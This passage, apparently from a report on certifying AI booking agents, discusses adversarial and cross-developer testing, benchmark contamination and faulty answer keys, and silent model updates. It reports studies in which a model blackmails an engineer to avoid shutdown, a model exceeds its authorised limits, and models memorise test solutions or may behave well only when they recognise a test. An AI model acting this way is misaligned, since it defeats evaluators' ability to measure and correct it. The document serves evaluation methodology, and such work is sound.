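An adversary causes more trouble than a new partner because it can choose the situation. If the dock agent double-books in only 1% of sampled situations, a supplier who finds one of them can recreate it every day by sending the same message. In Yeon and colleagues' results, the upper limit on the agent's success varied with the attacker's method. With fakes posing as better alternatives, the limit was 43% when the attacker prepared several candidates at once and used the most promising, 37% when it revised its fakes without seeing the agent's choices, and 20% when it revised them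 with those choices visible. They accept that a stronger attacker might lower the limit further.

When an agent is tested against an attacker, failure is stronger evidence than success. An agent that succeeds at most 20% of the time against one attacker cannot do better against the worst attacker, but one that succeeds at least 95% of the time might fail every time against a different attacker. A laboratory can therefore reject an agent based on a simulated attack and expect the verdict to stand as attackers improve. If the laboratory approves an agent, the certificate has to specify the simulated attack, and buyers would need to judge whether a real attacker could mount a stronger one.

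## Experiments that pair agents from different developers

A laboratory could test the dock agent with every agent from other firms to see how it works with them. Protocol certifiers can skip such tests because they can rely on the standard, but a laboratory certifying AI agents can skip them only if an agent's results alone, or with a copy of itself, predict its results with another developer's agent. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that results from these solo and same-agent tests are a rough guide on some tasks and badly misleading on others.

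### The number of pairings

Suppose ten developers sell booking agents, which makes 45 pairs of developers. If each developer has three versions in use, each pair of developers has nine pairs of versions, for a total of 405. An agent may also behave differently as a supplier than as a retailer, so the laboratory has to test each pair in both role orders, or 810 pairings. With 20 booking scenarios, and the 299 failure-free trials needed to rule out a 1% failure rate in each, the total is

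$$45 \times 9 \times 2 \times 20 \times 299 = 4{,}843{,}800 \text{ episodes}$$

This would cost about $145,000 at three cents a run, the cost in Bhardwaj's experiments, or $24 million at $5 for a complex run. Each episode also needs two agents. When a developer replaces one version, testing the new version in both roles with each of its 27 possible partners takes another 322,920 episodes.

Testing larger groups takes far more episodes. If a delivery also involves a haulier's agent, and any developer's agent can take any of the three roles, testing all 19,440 combinations takes 116 million episodes. Adding a fourth role raises that to 2.4 billion episodes.

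Drawing a new pairing and a new scenario at random for each trial takes fewer trials. If 299 trials passed without a failure, they would show that the average failure rate across the market is below 1%. But suppose one of the 405 pairs always fails and the others never do. The average failure rate is then only 0.25%, even though the two firms that use the bad pair would see it fail every time. There is a 48% chance that the 299 trials never include that pair.

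### A cat, a dog and a light bulb

In self-play, an agent works with a copy of itself, while in cross-play it works with an independently developed agent. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, compared the two using small games in which the players share every reward and cannot agree on anything beforehand.

In Cat and Dog, a wall separates two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog on her side. She can end the game for a reward of 1, remove the wall for a penalty of 5, or choose without penalty whether to turn on a light bulb on Bob's side. Bob then either stops for a reward of 0.5 or guesses the animal, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

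Two players who had agreed that "on" means cat would score 10 every time, and so would two players who had agreed that it means dog. Without an agreement, the safe choice is to remove the wall, which gives $10 - 5 = 5$. If Alice uses the light and believes with probability $q$ that Bob will read it her way, she should expect

$$10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10$$

This is more than 5 only if $q$ is above 75%, so an agent that knows nothing about its partner's convention should remove the wall.

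The agents often used the light instead, although the instructions explained cross-play and told them to maximise their score in it. In one recorded game, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, reasoned that neither meaning was better, but still turned the light on to mean cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that the natural meaning was dog. Gemini 3 Pro used the same convention consistently across games, which helped it coordinate with itself but caused trouble with other models. Mixed pairs scored well below 5 on average.

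Hayler and colleagues later repeated the experiment with four models, two of them newer versions. Each pairing played only five games, so the scores for individual pairings mean little, but the 60 games between different models averaged about 2.9, plus or minus roughly 1.5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 in all 20 of its games as Alice, which required it to remove the wall every time. A laboratory that had tested Gemini 3 Pro would have learned little about how its successor behaved.

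The contrast between self-play and cross-play is clearest for what Hayler and colleagues call code agents, which write a program that plays both roles. The researchers collected six programs from each model and paired them in different ways:

| Model | A program with itself | Two programs by the same model | With other models' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
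| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

Every model scores very well in the first column. The second column's exact figures are uncertain because they rest on only three pairs of programs per model, but they show that some models did not use the same convention in all their own programs. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did use a single convention, and they had the worst scores with other models. Across the mixed pairings, 51% of games ended in a wrong guess or a similar failure, compared with none when programs played themselves.

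Many programs based their convention on an ordering, but reasonable orderings can give opposite answers. One might match cat, the first animal alphabetically, to "on", while another treated off and on as 0 and 1 and so matched cat to "off".

### Names, languages and settings

The conventions came from the wording, so changing the wording could change them. Hayler and colleagues prompted agents 100 times from the same position in Cat and Dog, then renamed the signals or translated the rules without changing the rewards. GPT models removed the wall more often when the signals were a red light and a blue light instead of on and off. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed it less often. Qwen3-14B also more often gave up for the reward of 1, especially when the rules were in German. Translation can also reverse an alphabetical convention, because *Hund* (dog) comes before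 *Katze* (cat).

Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy reduced how often it removed the wall from about 75% of the time to about 5%. The rest of the time, it turned on the light no matter which animal it saw, so Bob could not use the light to identify the animal. Knowing that the partner was a copy should have helped an agent with a stable idea of the natural convention.

General ability did not reliably predict how safely a model would act. With the original wording, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think nearly always made the safe choice, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in only 6% to 11% of attempts, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 0% at the lowest reasoning setting to 74% at the highest. If each version in the booking market ran at three such settings, the 405 pairs would become 3,645.

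Agents also disagreed about which cue to follow when there were two. In another game, both players had to choose the same lever. One lever had a slightly higher reward than the rest, and another had a big red arrow on it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher reward.

### When the agents can talk

Alice has one light bulb for signaling, whereas the dock agent can ask a supplier what it means. Three studies of richer games found that mixed pairs can do reasonably well.

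In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of two agents half of the information needed to solve a puzzle, such as a path through a grid, and let them exchange messages until they had an answer. They chose 32 tasks that one agent with all the information should usually solve, and tested 11 models, each paired with a copy of itself. Every model was less accurate on average in a pair than alone, and the weakest models lost about half of their solo accuracy. More capable models lost steadily less, so a model's general ability did predict how it would rank in same-model pairs.

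Sun and colleagues paired one weak model, GPT-4.1-nano, with each of three strong ones. Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.35 out of 1, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, and one of each scored 0.73, well above the midpoint of 0.61. The results with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were similar, with the mixed pair scoring between two-thirds and four-fifths of the way from the weak model's score to the strong one's. Role order mattered a little, as the pair with GPT-5 scored 0.76 when GPT-4.1-nano went first and 0.71 when it went second. Sun and colleagues decided that testing all 121 combinations of their 11 models would cost too much, though at 50 runs per task that would have been about 194,000 conversations, a twenty-fifth of the number in the booking example.

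In a negotiation game, one mixed pair of models earned more in every setting than either model did when paired with itself. Another mixed pair did so only when the agents' goals conflicted most. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had two agents share a limited stock of materials, such as wood and stone, which each agent needed in particular combinations for its private projects. Each agent could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the stock of any material, neither agent earned anything.

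Yao and colleagues varied how far the agents' goals conflicted. In the hardest setting, the best joint result was only half the sum of what each agent could have earned with the whole stock to itself. In the easiest, both could have everything they wanted. These are the shares of the best possible joint reward that each pair achieved:

| Pair | High conflict | Some conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
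| GPT-5 mini with itself | 68% | 86% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 64% | 79% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 57% | 61% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 74% | 77% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 74% | 85% |

Yao and colleagues kept only the problems that all three models solved alone at the first attempt, so a test of single agents on these problems would have given all three a perfect score.

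The pair of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini did well under high conflict mainly because it over-ordered less often, in 11% of rounds, compared with 23% and 30% when each model played a copy of itself. The mixed pair found the best allocation slightly less often than two copies of GPT-5 mini did. Yao and colleagues suggest that different habits may help when agents' goals conflict. Identical agents can block each other. Hayler and colleagues mention a 2024 video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each waiting for the other to go first.

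The third study, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give a limited number of hints. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points out of 25, and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and the rest o4-mini scored in between. Earlier agents, trained by trial and error with copies of themselves, had typically scored much lower when paired with unfamiliar agents than either partner did with agents like itself.

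These results are consistent with those from Cat and Dog, because the games test different things. In the puzzles, a strong partner can notice a weak one's mistake, ask about it and check the answer. In Cat and Dog, both players may be competent and still fail, and they can't discover their disagreement in time. The Hanabi experiment also gave every player the same kind of instructions and the same way of keeping notes, which agents from different developers probably wouldn't share. When a team ran out of lives, a failure that a certifier would want to know about, the experiment still counted the points the team had earned, whereas many Hanabi studies score such a game as zero.

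Booking a delivery involves both kinds of problem. If the dock is full at 14:00, the supplier's agent can say so, and a competent partner will correct itself. The two agents that argued over a second acceptance could also talk, but neither asked what the other meant by it because each took its own reading for granted.

### Differences that chance could explain

Mixed and same-model pairs will rarely get identical scores, even if they are equally good. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, measured how much the scores of equally good set-ups can differ. They ran a customer-service agent on 100 retail tasks in three set-ups that differed only in how the agent used a shared record of earlier failures. The record was empty on the first attempt, so all three should have performed equally well.

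In the first full run, one set-up beat another by 18 percentage points, a gap that was statistically significant even after correcting for three comparisons. In the second run, the same set-up was 3 points behind. When Kaliyev and Maryanskyy combined the runs, none of the gaps was significant, and the data were compatible with a difference of up to about 15 points. They calculate that detecting a true difference of 10 points would take about 250 tasks if both set-ups attempt the same ones, and detecting one of 5 points would take about 1,000.

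Their figures come from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and one set of tasks. The gaps were close to zero on a small set of airline tasks. The 15-point figure is a good reason to be careful with modest differences from one run of an experiment, but these limits mean it isn't a threshold for other studies.

The failures in Cat and Dog are well beyond such doubt, since the rate rose from 0% to 51%. The pattern in Sun and colleagues' mixed pairs also looks real for their 32 tasks. Each configuration had 1,600 runs, enough to keep chance variation to two or three points, and the mixed pairs beat the midpoint by 9 to 15 points. However, all three pairs included the same weak model, GPT-4.1-nano, so the results may reflect that model more than mixed pairs in general.

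The negotiation results are less certain. The biggest advantage of a mixed pair over both of its members was about 12 points, from 160 rounds that were not independent because they were grouped in games of four. The pair of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini led at all three levels of conflict, which gives the finding some support. The lead of Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a negligible tenth of a point. In Hanabi, adding one stronger player to a team of five raised the score by about 1.7 points out of 25. Ramesh and colleagues tried only one combination of models and call the evidence preliminary.

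Chance is an even bigger problem for a laboratory that searches a large matrix for its worst pairing. Suppose each of the 405 pairs in the booking market had a true success rate of 90%, and the laboratory ran 100 trials of each. The chance that at least one pair scored 80% or lower would be better than even. The laboratory would need to retest that pair before attributing the low score to either agent.

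### Testing fewer pairings

One way to reduce the number of pairings is to test every agent with the same small pool of reference partners. Researchers who train agents to play games already do this, keeping some partners out of training for the final test. Hanabi has been a common choice of game since Bard and colleagues proposed it as a challenge for AI research in 2020.

With ten reference partners, the booking market would need 600 pairings instead of 810. This reduction is small, but it grows with the market because the number of pairings rises in proportion to the number of agents instead of its square. With 100 developers, there would be 6,000 pairings instead of 89,100. Testing a new version would take 119,600 episodes regardless of the number of developers.

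The pool only works if it represents the partners an agent will meet, and partners that look different may not test different things. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, give the example of two players who earn a reward by going to the same landmark. Five partners might take five different routes to landmark A, but an agent that always goes to A would succeed with all of them and fail with a partner who went to B. Rahman and colleagues therefore look for partners that require different best responses, so that an agent has to play differently to do as well as possible with each.

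A terse supplier, a chatty supplier and one that writes in French may all count as the same partner for the dock agent if each treats one acceptance as final. A supplier that expects two acceptances is a different partner, even if its messages look just like the others'.

*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for this kind of research, includes a ready-made pool for three games: Hanabi, a kitchen game called Overcooked and a food-gathering game. Some of its partners follow hand-written rules, some learned by trial and error, and, for the kitchen and food-gathering games, some imitate human players. Because a low score may be the partner's fault, the library divides the score by the best that anyone is known to have achieved with that partner:

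$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score of the agent with the partner}}{\text{best known score with the partner}}$$

If a supplier's clumsy agent can complete at most 60% of bookings with any partner, a dock agent that completes 54% with it scores 0.9 (54/60). Finding the best known score is hard. The researchers trained an agent specially for each partner, but some agents that had trained with many different partners did better.

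These methods come from work on agents trained for one small game each, and the pool in *JaxAHT* has no language models in it. Rahman and colleagues also assume that every partner is feasible, meaning that some agent could work with it reasonably well. A retailer can't assume that about every supplier's agent. Renaming a light bulb also changed how some language models played, so a pool that covers the important differences in one scenario might miss them in another.

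A second approach is to choose combinations carefully, as with the covering arrays used to test pairs of conditions. If every pairing might have its own fault, the laboratory still has to test them all, but it can run fewer scenarios for each. It could give each of the 810 pairings five scenarios instead of 20, arranged so that every agent still meets all 20 in both roles. That cuts the total to about 1.2 million episodes. This design assumes that no fault depends on both a particular pair and a particular scenario, but the second acceptance did.

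Covering designs save more tests when agents are tested in larger groups. With ten developers, 17 well-chosen groups of three, out of 120 possible groups, include every pair at least once. The laboratory could miss a failure that requires three particular agents, and when a group failed, it would have to work out which two were responsible. None of the experiments described here tests whether language-model agents fail in ways that suit these designs.

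The third possibility is to run part of the matrix and predict the rest. Sun and colleagues trained a statistical model on conversations between copies of the same model, then used it to predict how much mixed pairs would lose. It explained 41% of the variation, so its typical error was still about three-quarters of the error from predicting the average every time. Its inputs were mostly features of the conversation, such as its length and how often the agents agreed, so a laboratory would have to run a pair before predicting its score. For a model missing from the training data, the method could still rank the tasks by difficulty but could not predict the size of the losses, which is a serious limitation because laboratories most need predictions for new versions.

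Predictions based on each agent's average score fail when agents use conflicting conventions. Suppose four agents play Cat and Dog with the light, and two of them use each convention. Each agent scores 10 with the two that share its convention, counting a copy of itself, and −10 with the other two. Every agent averages zero, so a formula based on averages would wrongly predict zero for every pairing. If the laboratory knew which convention each agent used, it could predict every result perfectly. It could identify an agent's convention by pairing it with one reference partner that uses each convention. This would work for agents with stable conventions, as Gemini 3 Pro seemed to have, but not for those whose choice varied from run to run.

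### Shared conventions

Most of the pairings would matter less if the developers could agree on conventions beforehand. Models already share some conventions because they learned from similar text. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models by having them choose from a list of answers, where a choice succeeded if another player made the same one. The questions came from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture.

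Models from the same family agreed more than models from different families, so here too self-play would overstate how well a model coordinates with others. More reasoning didn't help. One model often ended long deliberations by picking the first option on the list, which doesn't help players agree if they see the list in different orders. Asking every model to choose the most culturally relevant answer raised agreement to the human level or above.

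Hayler and colleagues tried a more general instruction, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. Under their hand-written version, an agent must avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks whether a different but equivalent signal would have worked as well, and whether two interchangeable players could have swapped roles.

The instruction worked almost perfectly in Cat and Dog. In the repeat experiment with four models, every pairing scored 5 in every game once both agents had it. For code agents, the average score with other models' programs rose from −0.5 to 4.5, and failures fell from 51% to 1%. Showing agents examples of good coordination in other games was less reliable. Mixed pairs averaged about 4.8, but some still guessed wrong.

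The instruction could also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of a similar game, players can establish a convention in the first round and use it in the rest. Without the instruction, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With it, they made the safe choice in every round and scored 50. In another game, nearly all the code agents inferred the same convention from the labels on the cards and moves, and they scored 9.5 out of 10 when paired with other models' programs. The instruction led many of them not to use the convention, and the score fell to 7.1. In a game where two players must cross a fragile bridge one at a time, the instruction raised Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate from 14% to 30% because each player waited for the other.

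Hayler and colleagues think excessive caution is better than confident misunderstanding, which is fair for a dock, where a declined slot does less harm than two lorries arriving at once. They also had a language model search for a better instruction, and it found a single sentence telling agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations by the partner. This sentence did better than the hand-written instruction when Grok 4.1 Fast played itself, but neither raised scores in a small form of Hanabi.

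More specific instructions may suit agents that can talk to each other. Sun and colleagues told agents to state only facts they had, ask for the ones they lacked, combine both sets before deciding, and recheck their partner's answer. These instructions recovered about 38% (±14 points) of the performance that same-model pairs had lost by working together. Sun and colleagues didn't report testing them on mixed pairs.

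Shared instructions have the most direct evidence from language-model agents of any way to avoid testing every pairing, but they require every developer to adopt the same text and every agent to follow it. The trade body could go further and write into the booking standard that one acceptance makes a slot firm, leaving the general instruction for whatever the standard doesn't settle. The laboratory would still have to test the result. The 60 perfect games between different models in Cat and Dog rule out an average failure rate above about 5%, but the five games for any one pairing are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%.

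## What happens to a fixed test suite once developers know it

Developers will eventually learn what is in the tests, whether a laboratory tests agents individually or in pairs. Protocol testers publish their tests on purpose. The IPv6 Forum, for example, publishes every step of its ping test, so a manufacturer can run it in-house and fix any faults before applying for the Forum's logo.

A protocol test suite loses little value when developers know it, because the easiest way to pass a ping test, for example, is to write code that answers any ping, whatever data it contains. A programmer could instead store a reply to each of the tester's messages, but that would be more work than following the protocol.

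A language model learns from examples. If a developer trains the dock agent on a laboratory's 200 published booking cases, the model may learn to check for overlapping bookings, or it may learn only the right answers to those 200 cases. It passes all 200 either way, and reading the billions of numbers that make up the model won't reveal which it learned.

Makers of conventional products have tuned them to tests too. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but a model can learn test cases without anyone intending it, because developers train models on huge amounts of public text and code, which may include the tests.

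### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each task comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write its own fix. That fix must pass hidden tests taken from the project's fix. Three software engineers had checked each task, and developers routinely quoted the score when they released a model.

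OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark. OpenAI used one model to question three others about each task, for up to 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one official fix, including the line numbers, from a prompt that identified the task only by its ID. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

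OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests loads a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description.

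The flawed tests make the exposure worse. When a test requires a name that the task never states, a capable agent that has never seen the task fails, while one that remembers the name passes. OpenAI found something similar when GPT-5.2 worked on a task that required an unstated parameter, edit_only. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had such a parameter.

Claude Opus 5 had scored 97% by September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. It therefore failed 15 of the 500 tasks. Unless someone had repaired the tests, it passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Perhaps the engineers were too strict, or a strong model can guess many of the hidden requirements. It is at least as plausible that the model remembered the solutions, and the score doesn't help to decide among these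 explanations.

The research group Epoch AI also calls the benchmark flawed, though its *SWE-bench Verified* cites an earlier estimate that only 5–10% of tasks contain errors. The 82 flawed tasks that OpenAI's audit found would be 16% of the full set even if every task outside the audit were sound.

The hidden tests can also be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed fixes that the automatic grader had passed, and they would have rejected many of them. Maintainers can reject a fix that works, so the grader was not necessarily wrong in all those cases, but the finding limits what a buyer can infer from a pass.

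### Wrong answers in the answer key

Other suites have similar problems. An earlier check found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. *SALUS* (2026) describes a manual review that found errors in 68 (34%) of 200 random tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns English questions into database queries. BIRD's team had issued corrections in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 faulty tasks were still unchanged.

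Many of these errors are mundane. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) lists corrections to a test of office work. Some questions contained "more than" when the answer key was written for "less than". Another question was about who had the fewest overdue tasks, but the key excluded everyone who had none. In ten email tasks, an agent that copied the text in its instructions exactly always failed, because the key used a different form of line break.

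Repairing a task can change its pass rate substantially. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares two versions of Terminal-Bench, a suite of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Across all the agents tried, the pass rate on one repaired task rose from 5% to 80%. On another it fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. A broken installation had left that task's grader without a correct answer to compare against, and it had been accepting outputs that the repaired version rejects.

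A pass mark of 100% works for the IPv6 logo because protocol suites contain few mistakes and the rules are precise. If a suite's answer key contained wrong answers, the same pass mark would reject every agent that answered correctly, and the agents most likely to pass would be those that had seen the key.

### Training on similar cases

A developer can spoil a test without using the test cases themselves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model acting as an agent can do something seriously wrong to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three such scenarios.

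The researchers generated thousands of other dilemmas with the same structure and trained the model on responses that resisted the temptation. This cut the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. But the model showed no corresponding improvement in a separate automated audit, which put it in many other kinds of situations.

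Kutasov and colleagues improved both results with a very different kind of training, using conversations in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas. The resulting model reached about the same rate on the original test as the one trained on test-like cases, with one twenty-eighth as much data, and it did better in the audit. A certifier who saw only the 1% rate could not tell which model they were assessing. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general.

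These experiments show that keeping the exact test cases secret isn't enough if developers know what kind of case to expect. They used older models and one family of tests, so narrow training may carry over in other settings.

### Disputes over the set-up

A developer who knows the suite can also dispute how the tester runs it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, chose plain control software to make comparisons between models fair. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objects that this software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

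François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out software built for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. He concedes that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

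ARC Prize now publishes scores for both arrangements. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves its reasoning and summarises long histories. These are the best scores for three models, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
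| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With a pass mark of 90%, all three models would fail on the standard set-up and pass on the adapted one. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% on the standard set-up, according to Faisal, which is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score on that set-up but well below Astra's adapted score.

Both columns are accurate. The standard set-up is better for comparing models, but a retailer buys a whole agent, so a certifier should test the dock agent with the control software the retailer will run and name that software on the certificate.

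### Recognising a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect a test, but a language model may do it unprompted from small clues, such as a supplier called Example Ltd or an order numbered 12345. In the reasoning OpenAI published for the edit_only task, GPT-5.2 wrote "Hidden tests will check new behavior" while planning its fix. Counting remarks like this gives only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests, because a model can respond to the clues without mentioning them.

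Recognition matters if it changes what the agent does. Suppose an agent recognises a share $r$ of the test cases and always behaves well in those, but fails at a rate $f$ the rest of the time, as it does in real use. The laboratory will measure a failure rate of

$$(1-r)f$$

If the dock agent double-books one real delivery in twenty but never does so in the 90% of tests it recognises, its failure rate in testing is 0.5%. It then has a 22% chance of passing all 299 trials meant to rule out a failure rate of 1%. An agent that failed one time in twenty in tests too would have almost no chance. Running more trials would give a more precise estimate of the 0.5% rate in testing, not of the 5% rate on real deliveries.

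This makes a very good safety result hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model stays within its authorised limits when it faces a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, exceeded those limits 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The newer model may behave better, or it may be better at recognising the test. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites test recognition as one reason to distrust OpenAI's evidence about Astra. A laboratory can make recognition harder by building its cases from records of real bookings, with the names and untidy notes left in.

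### Secret suites

The obvious remedy for exposure is to keep the test cases secret, as ARC Prize has done for years. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes 100 private tasks for checking whether a model had overfitted to the public ones. ARC Prize calls its current hidden set "semi-private". The term fits any secret test of a hosted model, because the tester has to send the tasks to the provider's servers.

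A tester who keeps both a public and a secret test set can compare scores on the two as a rough check for exposure. GPT-5.6 Sol's official ARC-AGI-3 score was 7.8%, compared with 13.3% on the public games. The public games might have leaked into its training, or they might just be easier, so the tester would need to compare this gap with the gap for people or models that had seen neither set.

Secrecy makes a result much harder to contest. OpenAI found the problem with the ARC-AGI-3 software by studying the model's attempts and rerunning the public games. With a secret suite and no records, it would have had only a low score. Because BIRD's tasks were public, outsiders could find the errors that its own team had missed. A secret suite may contain as many errors, and a supplier who failed because of one would have no way to prove it.

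A laboratory could let rejected suppliers see the cases they failed and then retire those cases. Under the plan that allows 21 failures in 300 trials, every rejection would use up at least 22 cases. An independent auditor could instead check the whole suite in confidence, which would use up fewer cases, but suppliers would have to trust the auditor.

The laboratory also has to limit resubmissions. If each of ten equally poor versions of an agent has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

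OpenAI favours tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, though it admits these take a lot of resources. In the meantime, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench whose tasks showed fewer and milder signs of exposure.

### Rotating and generated suites

The testing firm Artificial Analysis has since replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its indices, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. People wrote DeepSWE's 113 problems specially for it, so models had no published solutions to learn from. Its makers will need new problems once solutions circulate. *Benchmarks as Software* argues that maintainers should routinely update benchmarks, as they would a program.

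Changing the problems each year makes scores harder to compare. Suppose an unchanged agent would solve 70% of all possible problems of a certain kind. Its scores on two random sets of 113 problems would differ by more than six percentage points about a third of the time, even if the sets were equally hard on average. If the sets differed in difficulty, a supplier with a lower score this year couldn't tell whether the agent had become worse or the test harder. The laboratory can correct for this by running some of last year's agents on this year's problems, if those agents are still available unchanged.

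A generated suite avoids some of these problems. The laboratory publishes the program that produces the cases but uses a secret seed to draw a new batch for each product. Scores from different batches are comparable within the usual sampling error. After the test, the laboratory can give the supplier the seed, so that the supplier can regenerate the cases and check every answer. This does not reveal the cases in later tests, because the next product gets a different batch.

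But generated cases need checking. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) used generated tasks to test how agents deal with emotional customers. It replayed the reference solutions automatically and also had all 580 tasks reviewed by hand, which showed that 101 needed correction. A laboratory that drew new tasks for every product would have to repeat that work each time, unless the program could work out the right answers itself. The program could do that for double-booking, but not for whether an agent gave up a convenient slot too readily.

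Developers will also train on the output of a public generator. This doesn't invalidate the certificate, because an agent that has learned to handle every case the generator can produce meets a requirement stated over those cases. But the results of Kutasov and colleagues are a reason to expect the agent to do worse on other cases, such as notes that contain a condition if the generator never writes them.

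## How deployed agents change after they are tested

A certificate can also go out of date when the agent changes. The IPv6 logo covers a numbered software version, but the dock agent has no single version number, and several companies can alter parts of it without telling the retailer. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects its behaviour and is not publicly disclosed.

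### What a model's name fixes

Providers use two kinds of name for a model. A snapshot identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, refers to one frozen version. An alias, such as gpt-5, can be pointed at newer versions by the provider. DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Customers can't always tell from a name which kind it is. For example, Anthropic's identifiers since the Claude 4.6 generation have no date but still refer to fixed snapshots.

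A snapshot identifier mainly fixes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Many other parts of an agent can change:

| Part | Example of a change | Does a snapshot identifier fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Further training makes the model readier to accept proposals | Yes |
| Numerical precision | A host stores the weights in fewer bits to save money | Only if the host promises it |
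| Serving software | A new version selects tokens slightly differently | No |
| Routing | Some requests go to a different group of servers | No |
| Safety filters | A stricter filter blocks notes that mention chemicals | Not usually |
| System instructions | The retailer edits the dock's opening hours | No |
| Tools | The calendar vendor changes how free slots appear | No |
| Memory | The agent stores a note that one supplier is often late | No |

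The retailer can keep its own record of changes to the instructions, but it has to rely on the provider for records of most of the changes listed in the first five rows.

### From the evaluation to the served model

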